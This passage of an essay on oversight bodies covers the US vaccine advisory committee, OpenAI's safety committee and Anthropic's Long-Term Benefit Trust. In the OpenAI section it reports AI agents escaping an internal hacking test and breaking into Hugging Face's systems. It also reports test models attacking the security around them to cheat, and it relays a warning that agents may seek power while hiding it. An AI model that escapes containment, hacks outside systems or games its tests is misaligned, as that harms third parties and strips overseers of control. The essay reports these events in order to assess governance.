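Two of these changes were small. Most American flu vaccine no longer contained thimerosal, and most toddlers already got the chickenpox vaccine separately because the combined shot causes slightly more seizures from fever. The hepatitis B vote was a larger change because it ended a default that protects babies whose mothers' infections go undetected.

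The CDC's director was supposed to be a check on the committee. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez, a government scientist, as director at the end of July, and the White House dismissed her on 27 August. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve the vaccine committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss career officials without cause. Kennedy denied asking for blanket approval and said she had told him she was not trustworthy. Several of the agency's senior scientists resigned in protest. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director and now ruled on the recommendations of Kennedy's appointees.

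O'Neill made the largest change without review by even the new committee. On 5 January 2026 he cut the number of vaccines that the CDC recommends for all children from 17 to 11. Murphy records that O'Neill relied on comparisons with other rich countries and on the advice of three other health officials, none of them from the CDC or the committee. The government argued that a shorter list would increase trust in the remaining vaccines.

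### A court empties the committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the three votes and the appointments of 13 of the committee's 15 members.

The case against the members rested on a federal law that requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of views for the work they do. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of experience, and that judges should defer to the agency's choice. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but the committee's charter required expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and by his count at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience of them. The others included a psychiatrist and a professor of operations management. Choosing members had usually taken about two years and included an open call for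 nominations. Kennedy's department took less than four months and did not publish a call.

The order is limited and preliminary, and Murphy called irreparable harm a close question. He also acknowledged that the members might have expertise that the government had not shown him. He did not reinstate the 17 former members. The law he applied restricted Kennedy's power to appoint members but not his power to remove them.

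*Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) sets out the government's objection to the remedy. The medical groups had asked the judge to stop the committee from meeting, and the government had asked him to suspend only as many members as needed to restore the balance. Murphy did neither. At a hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while any new member might be blocked too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The government did not appeal against the suspension of the new schedule or the votes.

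By then the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Kennedy lost the votes he had won, and the pediatricians have no working committee to recommend anything new. In September, for example, Stobbe reported in the Associated Press article *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the FDA had approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, while the CDC's recommendations had stalled.

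Kennedy and the White House have meanwhile worked through other channels. In August 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for children to get their shots at separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). A second body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, could have discussed such changes in public, but it last met in September 2024, and the department had let all its members' terms expire. In July the department rewrote the committee's charter to include alternatives to vaccination, such as dietary supplements, and then began looking for new members.

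### Whose advice doctors follow now

Many doctors and states stopped treating the CDC's recommendations as final long before the court ruled. On 19 August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states formed a similar one. By early 2026, about half the states had announced that they would not follow the CDC's shorter schedule. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, Brown (2026) found that some pediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some were writing their own.

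In September 2025 the insurers' main trade association, AHIP, also promised that until the end of 2026 its members would continue to cover every vaccine the committee had recommended as of 1 September. By choosing that date, the insurers kept following the old committee's advice after it had ceased to exist.

Each of these groups had been part of the committee's audience, and its advice carried weight in doctors' offices and pharmacies because they cooperated. They had relied on the committee because they believed its members knew the science, which Carpenter calls technical reputation, and they did not have the same confidence in the new members. In KFF's polls, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for vaccine information fell from 57% in July 2025 to 50% in September.

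Some of the old committee's powers could not pass to professional societies, however. A society can publish a schedule, but it can't require insurers to pay for the vaccines on it, and only ACIP can change what Vaccines for Children buys. Some legal protection for doctors also depends on federal lists. Murphy notes that on the day the academy published its schedule, Kennedy warned on social media that advice departing from the CDC's list was "not shielded from liability". Kennedy may have overstated the law, but his warning gave cautious doctors a reason to keep following the CDC's list.

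The government could also punish its rivals. In December 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $12 million in grants to the academy, which sued. A federal judge in Washington blocked the cuts while the case went on (Howell, *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*). A body that wants to take over a discredited overseer's role needs either money the government does not control or a court willing to protect it.

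The new arrangement has a drawback even where it works. Parents in neighbouring states can now get different official advice, and those who already distrusted vaccines have more reason to say that experts disagree. *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, shows that much of the argument has moved to state legislatures, and not all of them are trying to preserve the old schedule. Florida's leaders announced in September 2025 that they wanted to end all school vaccine mandates.

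### Why 2020 held and 2025 did not

The law does not explain much of the difference between 2020 and 2025. The president could dismiss the FDA's commissioner in 2020, as he could the CDC's director in 2025, and the health secretary could have taken back the FDA's power to authorise vaccines. The FDA's reviewers had civil-service job protections that ACIP's outside members lacked, but those protections had limits. In March 2025 Peter Marks left the FDA after officials told him to resign or be dismissed, and wrote that Kennedy wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies".

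The more important difference was what each leader needed from the overseer. In 2020 Trump wanted millions of people to take a new vaccine, and they were more likely to do so if the FDA vouched for it. Overruling the agency would have weakened the endorsement he needed. Kennedy wanted the government to recommend fewer vaccines, which required signatures and a committee's formal vote. He could get both from people he had appointed. Doctors' refusal to follow the new advice limited its effect but did not stop him from issuing it.

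In 2020, the FDA's strongest allies were the vaccine makers, and the White House needed their applications. The companies could decline to apply, and no official could apply for them. The pediatricians and states that opposed Kennedy in 2025 could ignore his decisions and sue over them, but they had nothing to withhold from him beforehand.

The form and timing of the attack also mattered. The 2020 conflict concerned one decision, with a date and a published standard that outsiders could check. Replacing the committee's members in 2025 affected all its later decisions, and on the day it happened, defenders could not point to harm to any particular vaccine. It also happened early in a presidential term, whereas in October 2020 the FDA's officials had to hold out for only a few weeks before the election removed much of the reason for haste.

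ACIP did have a published standard for its membership, in its charter and in a plan that set out what expertise members should have and how to find them. Murphy relied on both documents, although the government argued that they did not bind it. By the time he ruled, nine months after the removals, the new members had voted, the CDC had lost its director and many of its senior scientists, and the states had started to make other arrangements.

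## OpenAI's safety committee since 2024

Since its board failed to remove Altman in 2023, OpenAI has put in writing the powers of a new Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who review how the company develops and releases AI models. The committee can halt a release, and an agreement with California's attorney general backs that power. The committee's hardest year so far has been 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems.

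### From the company to the foundation

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI announces new Safety and Security Committee*, so he was helping oversee his own decisions. That September, after a 90-day review, it became an independent committee of the board. Peters, a reporter for The Verge, listed four members: the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who had stayed on from the 2023 board. Managers were to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and together with the full board, it could delay a release.

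In October 2025 OpenAI restructured to make it easier to raise money. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI said the change would benefit both because the foundation would own about $130 billion of shares and the business could pay for the computing power it needed. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation holds 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%. The foundation has more control than its stake alone would give it, because special shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

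### What the attorney general obtained

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. He agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out. These concern the committee most directly:

- It belongs to the foundation rather than the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.
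- A contract between the foundation and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend the board's meetings and receives its safety information.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

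Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments, according to State AG Report. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

Kolter told an interviewer that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing position, as Fortune (2025) reported. The main addition was that the foundation must now notify an outside party, the attorney general, before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

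The protection has gaps. The foundation's board can still reduce the committee's authority after giving notice. The agreement doesn't protect the committee's members from removal, so in this respect they are as exposed as the vaccine advisers were in 2025. The committee is not a party to the agreement, so enforcement depends on the attorney general learning of a breach. His office meets regularly with the company's senior managers and with a different committee of the foundation.

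It is also unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to release a model or can release it unless the committee halts it. If OpenAI needs approval, an undecided committee delays the release. If the committee can only halt releases, the model is released while the committee remains undecided, much as Challenger launched after Thiokol's evidence was judged inconclusive. The answer is in the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

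### The break-in of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the escaped models was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release.

The committee's known actions all came afterwards. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review, and that managers were briefing it regularly on new security controls and would discuss the results with it when the review was finished.

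Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, pieced together the earlier warnings. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents supposed to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the tests resumed. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events.

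If nobody told the committee, it was bypassed when it could have helped, perhaps unintentionally. Staff may have taken each event for a routine fault, and a committee that heard about every fault would have no time for anything else. Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so the weakness was not unique to OpenAI. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, was no use against a model that nobody planned to release. But its remit also covers the development of models, so it had the authority to ask for the tests to stop.

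The California attorney general's office announced an investigation of the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigators can ask for briefing papers and minutes, which may show what the committee knew and when.

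The attorney general also enforces SB 53, a California law under which AI companies can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of their own published safety plans. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. In May OpenAI published a separate plan to comply with SB 53, which Not For Private Gain reads as applying largely to models released outside the company. If that is right, the law offers little protection against dangerous internal tests, and the committee matters more for those tests.

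### The dispute over the preparedness team

Directors who meet occasionally rely on staff to find dangers. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

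The two accounts are closer than they sound. As Constantin noted, nobody disputes that different senior staff are now responsible for different risks, and no one appears to have lost a job. The disagreement is over whether people arranged this way are still a team. For the committee, it matters more whether someone still looks at the risks together. Constantin thought no single team now did, while by OpenAI's account that would be Jain's job.

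By the *Financial Times*'s dates, the break-up came after the Hugging Face incident and so cannot have caused it, although *OpenAI Report Card* places it right before. Constantin's article also described the change as streamlining before OpenAI sold shares to the public, but by September the company had decided to delay the sale, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026).

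### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own set of rules for models with dangerous abilities. A group of staff from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, judges the risks and makes recommendations to the leadership, as OpenAI (2025) described it. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The committee can step in after that. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the best-documented recent example, mostly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

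1. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.
2. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it did not restart its largest training run until 28 August.
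3. Staff tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.
4. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model, and judged that its safeguards were good enough for release.
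5. Two days later it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities.

OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcement of 1 September. Under the 2024 arrangement, managers were supposed to brief the members on the tests before the release, and the members could have asked for more evidence or refused to approve the release. The public does not know whether they accepted the safeguards at once or demanded some of them.

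The committee also had no written standard to apply. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became Critical, because the existing version did not describe the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI labeled Astra Critical without making the update, though it had announced in August that one was coming. In 2020 the FDA could judge a vaccine against a published rule. To stop Astra, the committee would have had to argue from its own judgment that the safeguards were inadequate, when the company had just judged them adequate.

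Still, OpenAI held back its most important model for several weeks, which must have been expensive. The committee may have insisted on the delay, or the managers may have chosen it themselves so soon after the break-in.

### Christiano's appointment and the two boards

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The foundation says he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

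In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI soon. He put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He argued that AI may soon speed up its own improvement by automating AI research, and that current training rewards agents in ways that could lead them to seek power and hide it. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

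The appointment also met a requirement of the agreement with Bonta, which gave the foundation until late October to have a second director who served only on its own board. Before Christiano joined, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and Kolter was the exception. Christiano can observe the company's board but not vote on it, so his appointment made the overlap nine of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as the bare minimum and a possible public relations move. Those motives may have played a part, but a company that wanted only a reassuring name could have found someone less alarmed about AI.

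The overlap matters most for the foundation's strongest power, replacing the company's directors. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on this, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano would need four of them to join their side. On the safety committee, the two would need only one more vote if the other members are still D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman and the committee decides by majority.

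Directors who sit on both boards hear about problems in the business early, which helps them oversee it. But Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", although she considers the deal stronger than earlier proposals. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large OpenAI customer.

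### Three dismissals and the outside assessors

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

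They appealed to the committee and two other oversight groups in an open letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak said managers had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email, through access she had asked the IT department to remove. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

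The letter warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, which could keep information from the committee. People may hold back even without that fear. Rodney Rocha never sent his strongest email about Columbia, although as far as anyone knows he was not afraid for his job. Clear rules on how staff may approach the committee directly would help even if all three dismissals were justified.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised in September to give such researchers access like that of employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even restricted assessors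 could give the committee evidence from outside the company's chain of command, if they can take it to the committee directly.

### Whether a few part-time directors can do the job

Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can supervise such a fast-moving company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff to oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

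OpenAI can answer that the committee does not work alone. Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people at the company work on safety, Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge. Part-time directors supervise most large companies, and their job is to question the experts rather than repeat the tests. Taylor argued that Christiano's technical judgment would also strengthen the committee.

That answer addresses expertise better than independence, because the 200 people report to the managers whose decisions the committee checks, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme. Even two or three people working only for the committee could read incident reports and talk to engineers between meetings, and they might have spotted the warnings of May and June. The company could hardly refuse to provide them, since the agreement gives the foundation's board the final say on what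 it reasonably needs. If the committee still has no staff, it is probably because the board has not insisted.

### Unused power and missing power

The committee has used its authority to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions had held up models on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. There is no public record of the committee halting a release that Altman was determined to make.

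A short record of vetoes does not show whether a safety committee is strong or weak. Suppose a company prepares twenty models, four of them with serious flaws. If managers expect the committee to be strict, they fix all four beforehand and it never has to stop anything. If they expect it to approve whatever they bring, it also stops nothing, and the four flawed models are released. If they are unsure how strict it is, it might stop two. It would help to know whether managers had wanted to go ahead in Kolter's two cases, and how much the delays hurt the company. Axon's advisers also met little resistance until they opposed something its founder badly wanted.

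To halt a release against Altman's wishes, the committee would need the company's managers to obey and its directors and staff to accept the decision. In some ways it is better placed than the board of 2023. Stopping one model threatens employees' jobs much less than removing the chief executive did. The committee could also name a specific danger, and the attorney general could go to court if the company defied it. But employees and investors own most of the company, and halting an important model would cost them money, especially with a share sale ahead. The directors of 2023 learned only after acting how the people whose support they needed would react, and the committee has not yet had such a fight with Altman in public.

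## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, put much of its oversight outside its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Their only power is to elect most of the directors who supervise its managers. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it created new classes of shares that gave its founders and employees powers of their own.

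### Who elects the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders of such a company can still elect directors who care mostly about profit, and the trust exists to prevent that. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic gave the trustees a special class of shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trustees can now elect and remove four of the seven directors.

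In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, the company described five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
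| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore fill those three seats without other shareholders' support, but their 50.1% gives them no vote on the four directors the trust chooses.

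The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. These figures imply a total of about 17 billion shares, so the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they would keep their votes after doing so.

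The founders must use their special share jointly. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so the public would decide. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that investors could not replace all their elected directors at once. The trust's share, by contrast, has no expiry date.

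### The vote of the employees

The trust does not have complete control over its four board seats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). They could apparently do this through the board's nominating committee, which can reject some of the trustees' choices and send them to a vote of the employees' shares.

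Nasdaq-listed companies normally need a nominating committee of independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board seats, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's control of the board seats therefore allows a founder to help decide which of the trust's choices to resist.

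Public descriptions of the employee vote are brief. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The newsletter Popular AI, in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), described them as covering "specified protections". Neither description specifies which of the trust's choices the committee can refuse, on what grounds, or how large a majority of employees must agree.

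Those terms affect how freely the trustees can choose directors. If the committee may object only to candidates who fail a written test, such as having no conflicts of interest, the trustees can simply pick someone else. If it may object to anyone, the trustees can elect only people whom either the committee or the staff will accept. It also matters whether the rule covers removals. If the trustees could dismiss a director freely but the employees rejected the replacement, the seat would stay empty and the trust would have fewer directors than before.

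An employee vote on the directors they choose could also help the trustees. In 2023, OpenAI's staff signed a letter that their colleagues could see, and some signed it even though they distrusted Sam Altman, whose return it demanded. In a secret vote, Anthropic's employees would not need to wait for others to go first or fear being the only name missing. They could also reject the trustees' choice without threatening to resign. A director they approved would have a much stronger claim to their cooperation. But even a secret vote would not be disinterested, because a dispute could harm employees' jobs and shares.

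### How the trust can be changed

The rules for changing the trust are only partly public. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, the charter in force in early October let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trustees consented and a supermajority of several share classes agreed, and it gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. However, Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and loops presumes that this rule is in the trust agreement, which was not public.

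Suppose the agreement required 75% of all general votes. The founders' new share would give them 50.1%, so they would need another 24.9%, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they own. Other shareholders could never reach 75% without the founders. The listing would thus have made the trust safer from outside investors acting alone, but not from founders and investors acting together. The real threshold may be higher, and the agreement may count each class separately.

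A voting agreement that the trust had joined, which could limit whom the trustees may appoint, was also private in early October, as was an agreement on investors' rights. On 22 October a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. Outsiders need the wording of the trust agreement because a summary of the trustees' powers would not show who can take those powers away.

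### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous, and the founders and most of the staff support the release. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trustees receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before its release, so they could learn of the danger in time. But they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they could only advise the company or work through the directors.

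In this example, all seven board seats are full. Two of the trust's four directors want to stop the release and the other five directors do not, so the trustees need to replace two directors to get a majority.

| Move | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| The trustees dismiss two of the directors they elected | The founders' share has no vote here, but the trustees may disagree among themselves |
| The trustees elect two replacements | The nominating committee and the employees, if the rule covers this choice |
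| The new board votes 4 to 3 to stop the release | Nobody, if the four stay together |
| The managers release the model before the new board meets | Only the old board, which supports the release |
| The founders try to abolish the trust's special share | The trustees, unless a supermajority can act without them |

The employees' vote is the most likely obstacle. If it blocked both replacements, the board would have five members and would vote 3 to 2 for the release. The trustees could propose other people, but each attempt would take time. The founders would only have to keep their majority until the model was out, and the managers might need only a few days to release it.

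A single vacancy among the trust's board seats would be enough to defeat the trustees, because the trust's remaining directors could at best tie the vote at 3 to 3. Under the charter described by loops, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so in this example Dario Amodei would break it in favor of the release. The board was close to this position in October, when one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, although Anthropic may have changed the tie-breaking rule in its new charter for the listing.

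The trustees might still lose the dispute even if they won every vote. The new board could order the managers to stop, but the order would work only if the engineers and the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power cooperated. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei for refusing, employees could threaten to follow him elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman.

It also isn't clear that the board would decide on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board. The new board could presumably insist on deciding, since it can replace the chief executive, but with a written rule requiring its approval for every major release, it would not have to argue for that authority in a crisis.

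### What the trustees have done

The trust's record consists mainly of appointments. Its known choices for the board include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic announced in April 2026. loops inferred from the division of seats that the trust also elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Jay Kreps, another director the trust chose, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October.

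The trust has also been slow to fill its own seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Two of the five seats were empty until October 2026, when the trustees added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. He joined the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, who had joined that summer.

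The delays began well before 2026. In an online forum discussion titled *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, one commenter complained that the trust had long had only three members. The commenter understood that the trust had been able for almost a year to fill the seat that would give it a majority on the board. The commenter was also concerned that neither the board nor the trust had any outside expert on AI safety.

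That last complaint still has merit. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, left the trust in 2024. The current trustees know about public health, security, financial crises and science, and they can ask specialists for advice. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' expertise may be enough for choosing competent directors, but it qualifies them less well to judge whether the managers' evidence about a dangerous model is sound.

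The remaining empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). His move raises a question about trustees' independence. He did not hold both positions at once, and the company may simply have wanted someone who already knew it. But trustees without shares can still have a financial interest in pleasing managers who might later offer them a job. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would reduce that risk.

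### The pledge to pause

The clearest test so far of how Anthropic treats its own restraints came in February 2026. Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The policy set levels of safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post about the policy, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. One longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so he could not steer towards the sirens.

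In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors carried on. The policy had been a promise the company made to itself and kept the power to rewrite.

The trustees had a formal role in such changes, because Anthropic consults them on revisions to the policy and the board approves the result. They do not seem to have objected publicly. They may have agreed, advised against the change and lost, or won concessions in private. The directors they had elected could not have blocked the change alone. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the trust had apparently elected at most three directors. The others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the trustees could have filled the deciding seat earlier, they bear some responsibility for lacking a majority.

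A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead and the world would be no safer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other measures to slow AI development had to apply to the whole industry. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it when it gave the pledge, because competition was foreseeable in 2023. A commitment that ends if rivals press ahead gives little protection when a company is most tempted to take risks.

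Competition will probably keep testing Anthropic's commitments. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic defends taking part in the race by arguing that the technology is coming anyway and careful companies should be among the leaders. That defence depends on the company staying careful under pressure, which the trustees are supposed to ensure. Their silence about the pledge therefore matters more than an ordinary advisory group's would.

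### How strong the trust is

On paper, the trust has more power over its company than most of the overseers described so far. Axon's advisers could only resign, and NASA's safety staff depended on the managers they checked. Anthropic's trustees can replace a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, and investors cannot vote the trustees out. None of the four current trustees sits on Anthropic's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The trustees also elect their own successors, so they could keep their seats after a failed attempt to use their power, unlike OpenAI's directors, who lost theirs.

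The value of that protection depends on the people it covers. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose others, so the trustees may share the founders' view of what is safe. This could help preserve the mission, as Frazier noted, but it makes a confrontation less likely. The directors whom the trustees elect also owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees. Those duties include considering the shareholders, and the directors may refuse to act as the trustees hope.

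The trustees also have reason to hesitate. Fortune (2026) described a paper's argument that OpenAI's guardians hurt investors and their own mission in 2023, because Altman stayed and the directors who cared most about safety left. Trustees who accept that argument will reserve their power for an extreme case. By then they may have no practice using it, and the staff will have no experience accepting it.

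The trust therefore looks strong enough to stop investors from gradually turning Anthropic into an ordinary company, because the trustees can respond one appointment at a time. It looks much weaker against a release that the founders and staff want within weeks. Filling the empty seats would help with both problems, and the trustees can do that themselves, although the employees' vote might limit whom they choose.

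### What the stock market changes

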